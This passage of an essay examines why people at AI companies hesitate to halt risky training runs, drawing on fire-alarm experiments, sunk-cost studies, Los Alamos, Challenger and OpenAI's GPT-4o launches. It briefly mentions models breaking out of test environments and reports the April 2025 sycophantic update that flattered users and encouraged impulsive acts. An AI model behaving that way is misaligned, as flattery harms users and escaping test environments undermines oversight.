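Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false, yet people hesitate when they see smoke and walk out when an alarm rings. He inferred that they hesitate because they fear looking foolish, and that they mistake this fear for doubt about the fire. When an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. He expected no such alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. He thought that anyone who waited until it was respectable to worry would wait too long.

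Grace (2021) agreed with about half of that essay but disputed its account of fire alarms, pointing out that people often ignore them. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then moved quickly when a person in a vest told them to go. She guessed that alarms save lives mostly by waking people up or alerting those who can't see the smoke. When an alarm does empty a building, she thought it was often because some authority required everyone to leave, which lets frightened people go without looking frightened.

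She mainly disagreed with the claim that people are stuck without an alarm. In her experience, somebody asks "can you smell something?" in an unworried voice, someone else sniffs and says yes, and a third person gets up to look. People are more cautious about showing concern when others are watching, so the group reacts later than it should, but it does react. She pointed to climate change, ozone depletion and early genetic engineering as risks that people took seriously even though no single event had settled the matter.

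The same process can also lead people to stop worrying. Grace and some colleagues once heard an extremely loud bang in a foreign city. They remarked on it, joked about bombs and changed the subject. Grace stayed worried and looked it up on her phone without telling the others.

Grace wasn't convinced that people hold back because they are ashamed of seeming afraid. A group that stays calm may have more information than one person, and these experiments can't settle whether groups underreact to real danger because the danger was never real. She also felt the same paralysis about things unrelated to fear, like wearing a cape in public or correcting a professor's equation. One explanation she considered was that walking out of a group looks like asking everyone to follow, which is humiliating if nobody does. If so, saying "I'm just going outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person" should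 make leaving easier, whereas it should make leaving harder if the trouble is shame about fear. Grace thought it would make leaving easier, but she was relying only on her own intuition.

The public debate about AI has since gone more the way Grace described. Worry has built up over several years, including among the employees who spoke to Mills. The incidents in which models broke out of test environments probably helped, because they gave worried people something to cite other than their own judgement. But this kind of change is slow, and Grace herself suspected that people would coordinate on AI too late. Slow change is even less help with Ben's run, which starts next month and which only a few people know enough about to question.

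### What staff at AI companies report

No survey or interview study published in 2025 or 2026 establishes how many people at the leading AI companies feel able to raise a safety concern with colleagues, let alone how many keep quiet out of awkwardness.

The closest evidence on this is a survey by Movchan Agency, reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026). Of the AI workers surveyed, 82% said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity, which are worries about careers and money, not embarrassment. The question is also broad, so an employee who let an exaggerated product claim pass is counted alongside one who kept quiet about a dangerous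 training run. I wouldn't use the 82% as an estimate for the companies that build the most powerful models. Still, 72% of the same workers said they would support a pause on AI capabilities, so people can apparently favor stopping in general and stay silent in a particular meeting.

A more suitable survey is under way for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It is anonymous and asks about barriers to speaking up. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, developed it with Coventry University and plans to publish a report.

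Other research is relevant but does not answer the question. HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* reports a survey in which three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour internally, but the respondents were people who use AI at work, not people who build it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives xAI 75% for its "speak-up culture", based on written promises of anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection. OpenAI (2026) published a policy protecting employees' right to raise concerns about AI safety. These promises address retaliation but not the awkwardness of raising a concern with a colleague.

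*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may also censor themselves in front of external reviewers, partly because they fear breaching confidentiality agreements, and recommends anonymous surveys and private interviews. The warning is a reasonable prediction rather than a measurement.

### Strangers, bosses and anonymous notes

If Ana barely knew Ben, she would have no friendship to lose, but she would probably still dread telling him. People are reluctant to pass on bad news even to someone they will never meet. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes how researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, some with good news and some with bad. When the message was important, fewer bad-news cards than good-news cards came back, except in Madrid. The fear of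 a label might be worse between strangers, because Ben would know nothing else about Ana. She would also find it harder to tell whether his calm was real. Grace's boyfriend could wake up at three in the morning and ask her whether she smelled smoke, but she hid her worry about the bang from her colleagues.

If Ana were Ben's boss, she would have much less to fear from a label, since questioning risky projects would be part of her job. She would also have power, and NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan in which feeling powerless played a key role in employees' silence. That feeling mattered less when employees thought their supervisor was open to hearing from them, as IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?* notes. But Ana might still put off the conversation, as bosses often do with struggling employees. Pluralistic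 ignorance could also get worse, because Ben's team would be watching her in particular. If she looked relaxed while still undecided, they might take that as her verdict and say nothing, and their silence might then reassure her.

An anonymous note would mainly protect Ana from the label. Suppose that of the 3 units she stands to lose by speaking, 2 are damage to her reputation and 1 is the dread of upsetting Ben. The note spares her the 2 unless Ben can guess who wrote it, which he probably can on a small team. It may not spare her the 1, since the people who found the postcards could have stayed anonymous too. With s at 1, the note is worth sending if it has more than a 10% chance of working, so at the original 20% she sends it. But Ben can't ask an anonymous writer what she has seen. If that cuts the chance to 5%, q × v is only 0.5, which is less than s, and she doesn't send it.

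Being able to send anonymous notes won't help Ana if her colleagues' calm has already persuaded her that the run is fine, because she will have no concern to report. An anonymous poll might still help if it asked everyone for their own estimate before they discussed the run. In the example of the five colleagues, all five would answer 10%.

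## Sunk effort and attachment to a project

Suppose Ana gets past the awkwardness and shows Ben her evidence. He accepts that the chance of an accident is about 10%. He still doesn't want to stop, because he has put eight months into the run.

Those eight months are a sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing or dangerous course because one has already put much into it. It is easy to confuse with ordinary persistence, which is often sensible.

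### What Ben's eight months are worth today

Suppose the company spent $8 million on salaries and computing over the eight months. That money is gone whether or not the run goes ahead, so it shouldn't affect the decision. Only what the company would lose from now on by stopping should count, which was $4 million in the earlier example. Perhaps $3 million of that is the cost of delay, and $1 million is the cost of Ben's team redoing preparation later, once the data and code are out of date. The company keeps any code that is useful for another project either way, so the value of that code shouldn't count as a loss.

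If Ben adds the $8 million anyway, stopping seems to cost $12 million. Each percentage point of risk is worth $1 million in this example (0.01 × 0.5 × $200 million), so he will stop only if the chance of an accident is above 12%, when he should stop if it is above 4%. At 10%, the company would be $6 million better off stopping, but Ben carries on, even though he and Ana agree about the risk.

Ben might have better reasons to finish. The run may need only two more weeks, the finished model may be very valuable, or restarting next year may cost far more than continuing now. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, mention an analysis of people waiting for a bus, in which staying at the stop can be rational because the longer they wait, the sooner the bus is likely to come. They also describe how Thomas Edison ignored sunk costs when his lamp factory was running below capacity.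 He worked out that making 25% more lamps would add only 2% to his production costs, because he had already paid for most of the plant, so he made them and sold them cheaply in Europe.

A manager who joined the company yesterday would find all of these reasons as persuasive as Ben does, so she is a useful check on him. If she would finish the run, he isn't escalating. However, the last two weeks of a run could carry most of the risk, because a model is usually at its most capable towards the end of training.

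### How strongly past spending affects people

Most of Arkes and Blumer's experiments were questionnaires given to students in Ohio and Oregon. In the one closest to Ben's situation, students imagined running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. The project had a $10 million budget and was 90% complete when a competitor began selling a faster, cheaper plane of the same kind. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) chose to spend the last 10% of the money. Other students read that the company had spent nothing on such a plane, and that an employee wanted to use its last $1 million of research funds to build one. Only 10 of 60 (17%) agreed.

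The two versions differ in more than past spending. In the first, $1 million completes a $10 million plane, whereas in the second it has to pay for a whole one. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and reran the second version with a $10 million plane. The answers were exactly the same, but the company now had to find ten times as much money. Even someone who ignored past spending could prefer paying for the last tenth of a plane to paying for all of it.

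The students also seemed to become more optimistic. When Arkes and Blumer asked new groups for the plane's chance of financial success, those who had sunk money into it said 41% on average, against 34% for those who hadn't. Ben's eight months could similarly raise his estimate of what the run will achieve, and he would sincerely report that estimate as his judgement. But optimism isn't the whole explanation. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, participants with a sunk cost still favoured continuing even when Arkes and Hutzel told them exactly how likely the project was to succeed.

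Another well-known question is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Students imagined that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, that both were on the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. More than half (33 of 61) chose Michigan, apparently to avoid wasting the larger sum. But 44 of 86 still chose Michigan when Arkes and Blumer changed the story so that a radio station was giving the trip away and the students had spent nothing. Some people may therefore simply prefer the trip with the higher price.

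A field experiment avoids most of these problems. The first 60 people who came to buy season tickets for a university theatre were randomly assigned to pay the full $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. Arkes and Blumer dropped six who had bought as couples and counted how many tickets the rest used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five, the groups no longer differed reliably.

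The effect of a sunk cost can fade over time, at least for theatre tickets, but it may not for projects. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 results from earlier research. In decisions about whether to continue a project, the effect tended to be stronger when more time had passed between the first investment and the later one. The average effect on such decisions was 0.44 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who had already invested would be keener to continue than one who hadn't about 62% of the time. That is a real difference, but plenty of people would still stop. The paper also found no reliable evidence that training in economics reduces the effect.

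The individual results varied a great deal. In a computer game about digging for treasure, most players ignored what they had spent on reaching an island when deciding whether to leave it. Some researchers also argue that studies of sunk cost have often confused it with nearness to completion, the same problem as with the radar plane. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) studied effort rather than money in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*. Participants worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for one that was better in every respect, but 23% kept the ticket they had worked for. About a third of this effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own.

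In nearly all of this research, only the person who continues loses by it, whereas Ben's run could hurt other people. In *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect*, Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues (2020) gave 130 people short stories, such as one about taking a niece and nephew to the cinema. The tickets had either cost $50 or been free, and the film either was boring or terrified one of the children. Having paid made people more likely to carry on when nobody suffered, but made no reliable difference when someone did. A second experiment of the same size failed to reproduce this contrast, but a third, with a more sensitive analysis, did. This is mildly reassuring about Ben, though a 10% chance of an accident is less vivid than a frightened child in the next seat.

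### Being the person who started it

The classic experiment on escalation examined the role of responsibility. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw had 240 business students play a financial executive at a struggling company. Half chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get an extra $10 million for development. The other half learned that someone else had already chosen. All then saw results for the next five years. Some saw the chosen division keep losing money while the other recovered, and the rest saw the opposite. Finally, all the students chose how to divide another $20 million between the divisions.

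Students who had picked the failing division themselves gave it about $13.1 million on average, compared with about $9.4 million from students who had inherited the choice. Students whose chosen division had done well gave it about $9.2 million. Bad news seemed to make people invest more if they had made the original decision.

The usual explanation is self-justification. A failed choice threatens people's good opinion of themselves, so they put in more to prove they were right. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey offer a simpler explanation in *Preference-based escalation*. Students who chose a division usually preferred it, while those who inherited the choice were a mixture of people who liked it and people who didn't. People can keep backing an option because they always thought it was better, without needing to protect their pride. Ben presumably chose his run because he believed in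 it, so he would be inclined to defend it even if nobody would blame him.

Attempts to replicate Staw's original result have had mixed success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment in Polish with 365 people and found no sign of the effect. Participants put somewhat more money into whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. However, the replication left out the short written justification that Staw had asked for from students who chose a division, and writing down your reasons might well make it harder to back down. Singer and Singer (1986) recreated only the condition in which people were responsible for a failure, and some participants cut the failing division's funds while others split the money about evenly. *A Replication and Extension of Three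 Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw.

The evidence that past investment leads people to escalate their commitment to a project is stronger than the evidence that personal responsibility does. Responsibility probably adds something in some settings, but people can escalate without it. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation but that neither was necessary. Handing the later decision to someone new therefore has limits as a remedy, though Barton, Duchon and Dunegan found conditional support for it in a working organisation.

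More evidence may not change Ben's mind either. In experiments by Schultze and colleagues (2012), people responsible for a failing decision judged the information they found to be more favourable to reinvesting than other people did, though they were no more inclined to look for favourable information. Ben could read everything Ana sends him, believe he is reading it fairly, and still conclude that it supports the run.

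### What stopping does to a team

If Ben would refuse a stranger for the same reason he refuses Ana, his attachment is a personal bias, not a social obstacle. It becomes social when other people's feelings about the work also affect the decision, starting with Ana's. In experiments by the psychologist Christopher Olivola, which Białek and colleagues describe, people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had spent time, effort and money on it. Ana watched Ben spend eight months on the work. She may feel that asking him to shelve the run would waste that time, and keep quiet even though she would gladly have cancelled the same run before he started.

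Ben also has to face his team. If he stops the project, he is telling them that their work came to nothing, and perhaps that he was wrong to ask it of them. Arkes and Blumer thought that people's wish not to appear wasteful caused the sunk cost effect. They asked 89 students to imagine having two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and being able to eat only one. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only two chose the $3 one. When the radar plane question was about someone else's company, 64% of students would have finished the plane, compared with 85% of those who imagined being the company's president. The scenario about the radio station's ski trip was meant to show the same difference but didn't, so Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion about personal involvement.

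Ben might be right to worry about his reputation. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner report three experiments with 3,888 people. Observers rated decision-makers who escalated their commitment as more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29% more money, and these decision-makers did prove more trustworthy. Colleagues may reasonably want to work with someone who perseveres when things get difficult, and halting a run for safety could make a team leader look like someone who gives up. But people in these experiments escalated just as much in private as in public, so they weren't just performing for an audience. Giving people credit for abandoned work might ease the fear of looking unreliable, but it probably wouldn't remove their attachment to the project.

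Project owners can also use sunk costs deliberately. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who said the trick was to start building new plants before the anti-nuclear movement noticed. He expected that by the time protesters challenged the licence, so much would be built that nobody sensible would halt it. Even if Ben has no such plan, his run gets harder to stop every month. Ana is more likely to succeed if she asks him early, but that is also when she has the least evidence.

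A manager who pauses a project must also decide what its staff will do. Arnold found as a manager that it was hard to think while people sat around waiting for his direction, and he saw three ways to deal with them during a pause, all bad. The manager can tell them to stop work, which is awkward and demoralising. He can tell them to find something useful to do, but they may then carry on making the AI more powerful without supervision. Or he can devise new work for them, which uses up the attention he needs for the dangerous system. Staff who don't know the plan may also fear losing their jobs and press him not to pause. These problems give managers more reason to put off the decision, as the managers Arnold had watched did.

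Researchers left idle by a pause still have to be paid, and the company should include their pay in the $4 million cost of stopping. The social obstacle is a manager's dread of facing them, which can delay a pause that is worth its full cost. A company can reduce both the cost and the dread by working out in advance what people will do during a pause and telling them.

Arnold's point that researchers may quit and continue the work elsewhere is different, because such departures affect whether stopping makes anyone safer. In the example, stopping Ben's run averts half of the expected loss. If half his team left and rebuilt the run elsewhere, stopping might avert only 15% of it, counting accidents at any company. That would be worth 0.1 × 0.15 × $200 million = $3 million, less than the $4 million cost. Arnold concluded that the researchers at the cutting edge have to understand the danger themselves.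 He doesn't say how often people leave over a pause, so a project owner who warns that people will leave should have particular people in mind.

### Los Alamos after Germany's defeat

The best-known example of scientists continuing a dangerous project comes from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Many scientists there had joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. By the end of 1944 there was good evidence that it would not, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. The laboratory continued its work and tested its first bomb that July.

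Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team, left the Manhattan Project in December 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he listed the reasons that others gave for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how their work was used.

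Robert Wilson, who led the experimental physics division at Los Alamos, stayed after Germany's defeat. In the documentary *The Day After Trinity* (1981), he said he would like to think he would have stopped then, thought it over and walked away, and he could not understand why he hadn't. He recalled that leaving "simply was not in the air" and that he knew of nobody who had suggested it. Wilson had been bold enough to organise a meeting at the laboratory about what the bomb would do to civilisation, although its director, Robert Oppenheimer, had discouraged him. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist there, later said that he had joined because of Germany and that it never occurred to him to reconsider when Germany was beaten.

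Wilson might have found it easier to imagine leaving if he had known why Rotblat left. But Rotblat had agreed to a request not to discuss his reasons, and told colleagues he was worried about his wife in Poland. Rotblat was the only one who had acted on the objection, and because he could not share it, his departure did not show the others that stopping was possible.

Neither Wilson nor Rotblat attributes staying to the effort already spent. Wilson describes something closer to momentum, and Rotblat describes curiosity, a wish to see a nearly finished project work. The argument about Japan was a substantive reason to continue, whether or not it was a good one, and someone who had just arrived at the laboratory could have made it. Both men gave their accounts some four decades later, knowing about Hiroshima.

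Clearer evidence of sunk cost comes from Washington. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned President Roosevelt in a memo that spending on the bomb was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of success. If the project failed, he wrote, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". He added that even eminent scientists might continue a project rather than concede that it had failed. He proposed a review by outside scientists. Byrnes was worried that the bomb might not work, not that it was too dangerous to build. Still, his memo shows that at least one senior official expected the money already spent to count against anyone who failed to produce a bomb.

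### The launch of GPT-4o

AI companies have produced much less evidence on this. The closest public case is OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks in order to meet a launch date that the company's leaders had set. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. One of the Post's sources said the company had "basically failed at the process."

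OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the Post that the tests had taken a single week, which was enough to complete them but not the best way to do it. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o rated the model's overall risk as medium, a level at which the company's rules at the time allowed release. That September, The Wall Street Journal reported that a later analysis had found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasiveness.

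A fixed date and a planned party are small investments compared with eight months of preparation, but they can have a similar effect. A tester with doubts on the fifth day would have known that postponing meant telling the whole company the celebration was off. Some of the pressure was also commercial, since the Journal reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference. An outsider with the same evidence would have faced that deadline too. It is unclear from the reports whether the testers would have asked for more time if only the date had been at stake.

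## Honest disagreement about the risk

Ben may refuse to stop simply because he thinks an accident is less likely than Ana does. Suppose he carefully considers everything she sends him and puts the chance at 1%, while she still puts it at 10%. Stopping would cost $4 million and avert an expected loss of $1 million by his estimate or $10 million by hers. Given their own estimates, he is right to go on and she is right to ask him to stop.

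### False alarms and missed hazards

A company that stops AI projects more readily will stop more safe ones (false alarms) and continue fewer unsafe ones (missed hazards), so it has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one missed hazard.

If Ben's run is safe, stopping it wastes $4 million. If the run would have caused the accident, stopping saves $100 million on average, less the same $4 million, so carrying on leaves the company $96 million worse off. With p as the chance of an accident, stopping is worthwhile when

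p × $96 million > (1 − p) × $4 million,

which gives the same 4% threshold as before. A missed hazard costs 24 times as much as a false alarm, so the company should put up with as many as 24 false alarms to avoid one missed hazard.

Most justified stops will therefore turn out to be false alarms. Even if Ana's 10% is exactly right, nine in ten runs like Ben's would have been fine. Ben can say afterwards that nothing would have happened, and he will probably be right, but that doesn't mean Ana was wrong to ask for a stop.

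The threshold depends on both the cost of stopping and the cost of an accident. If stopping cost $15 million, the threshold would be 15%, and even Ana should let the run go ahead. If the accident would also do $800 million of damage to people outside the company, the total loss would be $1 billion and the threshold would fall to 0.8%. Ben should then stop the run at his own estimate of 1%. So an argument that seems to be about probability may be about whose losses count. Ana and Ben could work out the threshold first, since they don't need to agree on the probability if both their estimates fall on the same side of it.

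### The case for stopping when a colleague asks

The argument that Ben should stop has four premises:

1. Ana has noticed a real risk.
2. Delay would reduce it.
3. The company can bear the cost.
4. Rivals will not simply do the same work less safely.

Ben can reject any of these without being cowardly or stubborn.

In the comments on *Preparing for “The Talk” with AI projects*, a critic told Kokotajlo that it was "kind of condescending" to assume that the objector knows more about an AI system than the person building it. Kokotajlo had called the builders' safety measures amateur, but the critic thought an outsider who knew nothing about the project was more likely to be the amateur. The critic also argued that people had come to fear AI because of particular arguments, so anyone who still feared a design to which those arguments didn't apply had chosen the conclusion in advance.

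Kokotajlo denied assuming that he knew more about the system than its builder. He said that building AI and making it safe are different skills, and that someone can be excellent at one and a beginner at the other. He also thought that people eager to switch on an impressive new AI would easily persuade themselves that the usual worries didn't apply. He argued from experience that designs that escape the familiar objections often turn out to be risky for some other reason. When the critic asked for a source, Kokotajlo didn't have one, but he gave examples, including "oracle" AI, which would only answer questions. People had proposed it as a safe design and later thought of several ways it could be dangerous.

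Those dangers came from reasoning about hypothetical systems, so they are weak evidence of how often real ones fail. The argument from experience also applies to every new design. It might justify a higher starting estimate of risk for all of the company's runs, but it gives Ana no reason to stop only Ben's. She would need evidence about his run, and he probably has some that she lacks.

The exchange nearly failed for social reasons. Kokotajlo was dismayed by the charge of condescension, called it a straw man and wondered whether he had touched a nerve. The critic said he had, and that they had almost not commented. Kokotajlo was glad they had spoken up. Both agreed that people can talk themselves into either conclusion, though Kokotajlo thought they were much more likely to talk themselves into going ahead.

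The critic also argued that high stakes are sometimes a reason to act quickly. A system might be safe only if its owners use it carefully, and a developer with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. Delaying could use up that lead. Kokotajlo largely conceded this. He said his month of delay was meant as an average over different possibilities, and that in some of them it might be better not to delay at all.

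Another commenter thought that preparing people for the conversation took little effort and was worthwhile, but that a powerful system held back only by its builders' doubts was already one of the harder situations to rescue. Kokotajlo replied that an extra month might produce a solution, or a convincing argument for another month. The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. Starting the run a month later averts very little if nobody learns anything in the meantime, but a two-week delay may well be worthwhile if Ana can name a two-week test that could change Ben's estimate.

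Ben probably knows better than Ana whether the company can absorb a halt, because he knows which machines would stand idle and who is waiting for the model. The company would also finish few projects if it stopped whenever anyone asked. If ten colleagues review each run and each has an independent 10% chance of objecting, at least one will object to about 65% of runs (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

This is a good objection to automatically granting every request to stop, but not to weighing each one. Ana can also ask for less than cancellation, such as a smaller run or a short postponement. OpenAI's two-week suspension of reinforcement learning in 2026 was a substantial loss, but one the company could bear.

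Some people may oppose halting a project because they expect rivals to do the work less safely. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped its pledge to pause. Suppose that if Ben stops, there is a 50% chance that a rival will do the same work with a 20% chance of the same accident. The expected loss is then 0.5 × 0.2 × $200 million = $20 million, the same as with Ben's run, so stopping costs his company $4 million without making anyone safer.

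But suppose the rival has a 50% chance of doing the work whatever Ben does. Ben's run then adds $20 million of expected loss to the rival's, and stopping it averts the full $20 million. So the argument works only to the extent that stopping changes what the rival does. A rival already training as fast as it can won't change much if Ben waits a month. The argument is more persuasive against leaving the field altogether. But every company that considers itself the careful one can make the same argument, and they can't all be right.

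Continuing the project may also help rivals. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that security experts at major AI companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated those companies already, and that "if they really wanted something, they could take it." If the experts are right, Ben's finished model could strengthen the competitors he is worried about.

Rules that bind everyone would address the objection better than anything Ana can say to Ben. Kokotajlo now works on this approach, and Lawfare describes his *AI 2040: Plan A* as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Ana can't offer Ben such a policy next week, so if a rival really would step in, he can reasonably refuse her and still support a general slowdown.

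### The burden of proof and the Challenger launch

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision often depends on who has to prove what. Neither Ana nor Ben can be given the whole burden of proof if the threshold is 4%, because requiring Ana to prove that the run will cause an accident would let it go ahead at a 10% risk, or even a 50% one, while requiring Ben to prove that it can't would stop it at 1%.

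The best-known dispute about this took place on 27 January 1986, the night before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger. Forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site in Florida to fall well below freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints too stiff to seal quickly. On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

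Witnesses told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, explained the evidence again until they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

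Before a launch, a contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready. Boisjoly testified that this time the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund said he realised only days later that the roles had switched. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he told the Commission. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that five of the seals didn't fail, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

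The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned* quotes Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer on the call, who said they had been arguing that the cold increased the risk significantly. Such an increase can be a sufficient reason to wait even if the launch would most likely succeed.

NASA's managers remembered the call differently. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's history of its Marshall Space Flight Center, argues that the Commission oversimplified events and dismissed the testimony of Marshall's staff. In this account, the managers had studied the joints for years and sincerely believed they were safe. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, denied ever asking Thiokol to prove that the O-rings would fail. The managers said they were questioning a contractor's reasoning, as they usually did, and needed hard data to overturn a rationale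 NASA had relied on since the second shuttle flight.

The engineers' data did look contradictory. Hot gas had leaked past O-rings on a flight at 75°F, while four motors test-fired on the ground at 47°F to 52°F had shown no such leak. Thiokol's engineers had reasons for discounting these results, but no statistical analysis to support those reasons.

Such an analysis would have helped, but neither side had done one. The NASA chapter counts 20 earlier flights at 66°F or above, of which three had trouble with the O-rings in the boosters' field joints, which were assembled at the launch site. All four flights below 63°F had the same trouble. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with trouble would be only about 1 in 300. This wouldn't have proved that Challenger would fail at the forecast 29°F, but it would have been good evidence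 that cold weather made trouble more likely.

The chapter is NASA's history of its own managers, so it makes sense to allow for some institutional loyalty. It doesn't excuse them entirely, since it calls their engineering analysis weak and the conference call a classic case of groupthink. It also supports the engineers on an important point by reporting that Cecil Houston, Marshall's representative at the launch site, told a Thiokol colleague at the time that he was surprised to see the roles reversed. Perhaps nobody at NASA meant to demand proof of failure, but Thiokol's staff heard such a demand and acted accordingly.

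Scholars also disagree about whether the launch was wrongdoing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, called it a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. She had expected to find that managers had broken the rules, but the apparent violations turned out to follow NASA's procedures, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Over several years, engineers and managers had grown used to O-ring damage because the shuttles kept returning safely. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

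Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, rejected the word "mistake" because he thought it hid the responsibility of the people who chose to launch Challenger. NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, without using data from actual flights. Feynman estimated 1 in 100 from past performance. Nobody told the crew about the engineers' warnings.

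Vaughan is probably right that most of the people involved believed what they said. But a sincere estimate can still be careless. Honest disagreement justifies refusing a request only if the person refusing has looked at the evidence, so Ana is entitled to ask Ben where his 1% came from.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI faced a smaller version of this problem in April 2025, when some testers had a bad feeling about an update to GPT-4o but the measurements looked good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released the update and that it made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

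The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model by hand, and ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare their reactions. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions, and it released the update.

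The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call".

The company's release process had no test for sycophancy, so good results on other tests couldn't rule it out. The A/B test may even have favored the more sycophantic model, since people often like being flattered. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were among the few pieces of evidence about the problem.

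Even a vague impression can justify waiting. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would be uneasy about 6 faulty ones and 18 sound ones. An update that made them uneasy would therefore have a 25% chance of a serious fault (6 out of 24), compared with 10% for updates overall. Three out of four such warnings would be false alarms, but a week's delay could easily be worth it.

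These percentages are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones. It made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after launch, but it hasn't said how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine, so it is hard to judge how unreasonable the decision looked at the time. OpenAI also doesn't say that any tester asked for a delay, or that anyone was afraid to. Its account describes a mistake in weighing the evidence rather than a social obstacle.

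OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside commentary, had called the company's initial explanation "paper thin". OpenAI's fuller account is more useful because the company admits in it that it overruled a warning. The new policy will presumably cause more false alarms, and OpenAI will have to keep accepting them even after the embarrassment of April 2025 fades.

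### Telling disagreement from social pressure

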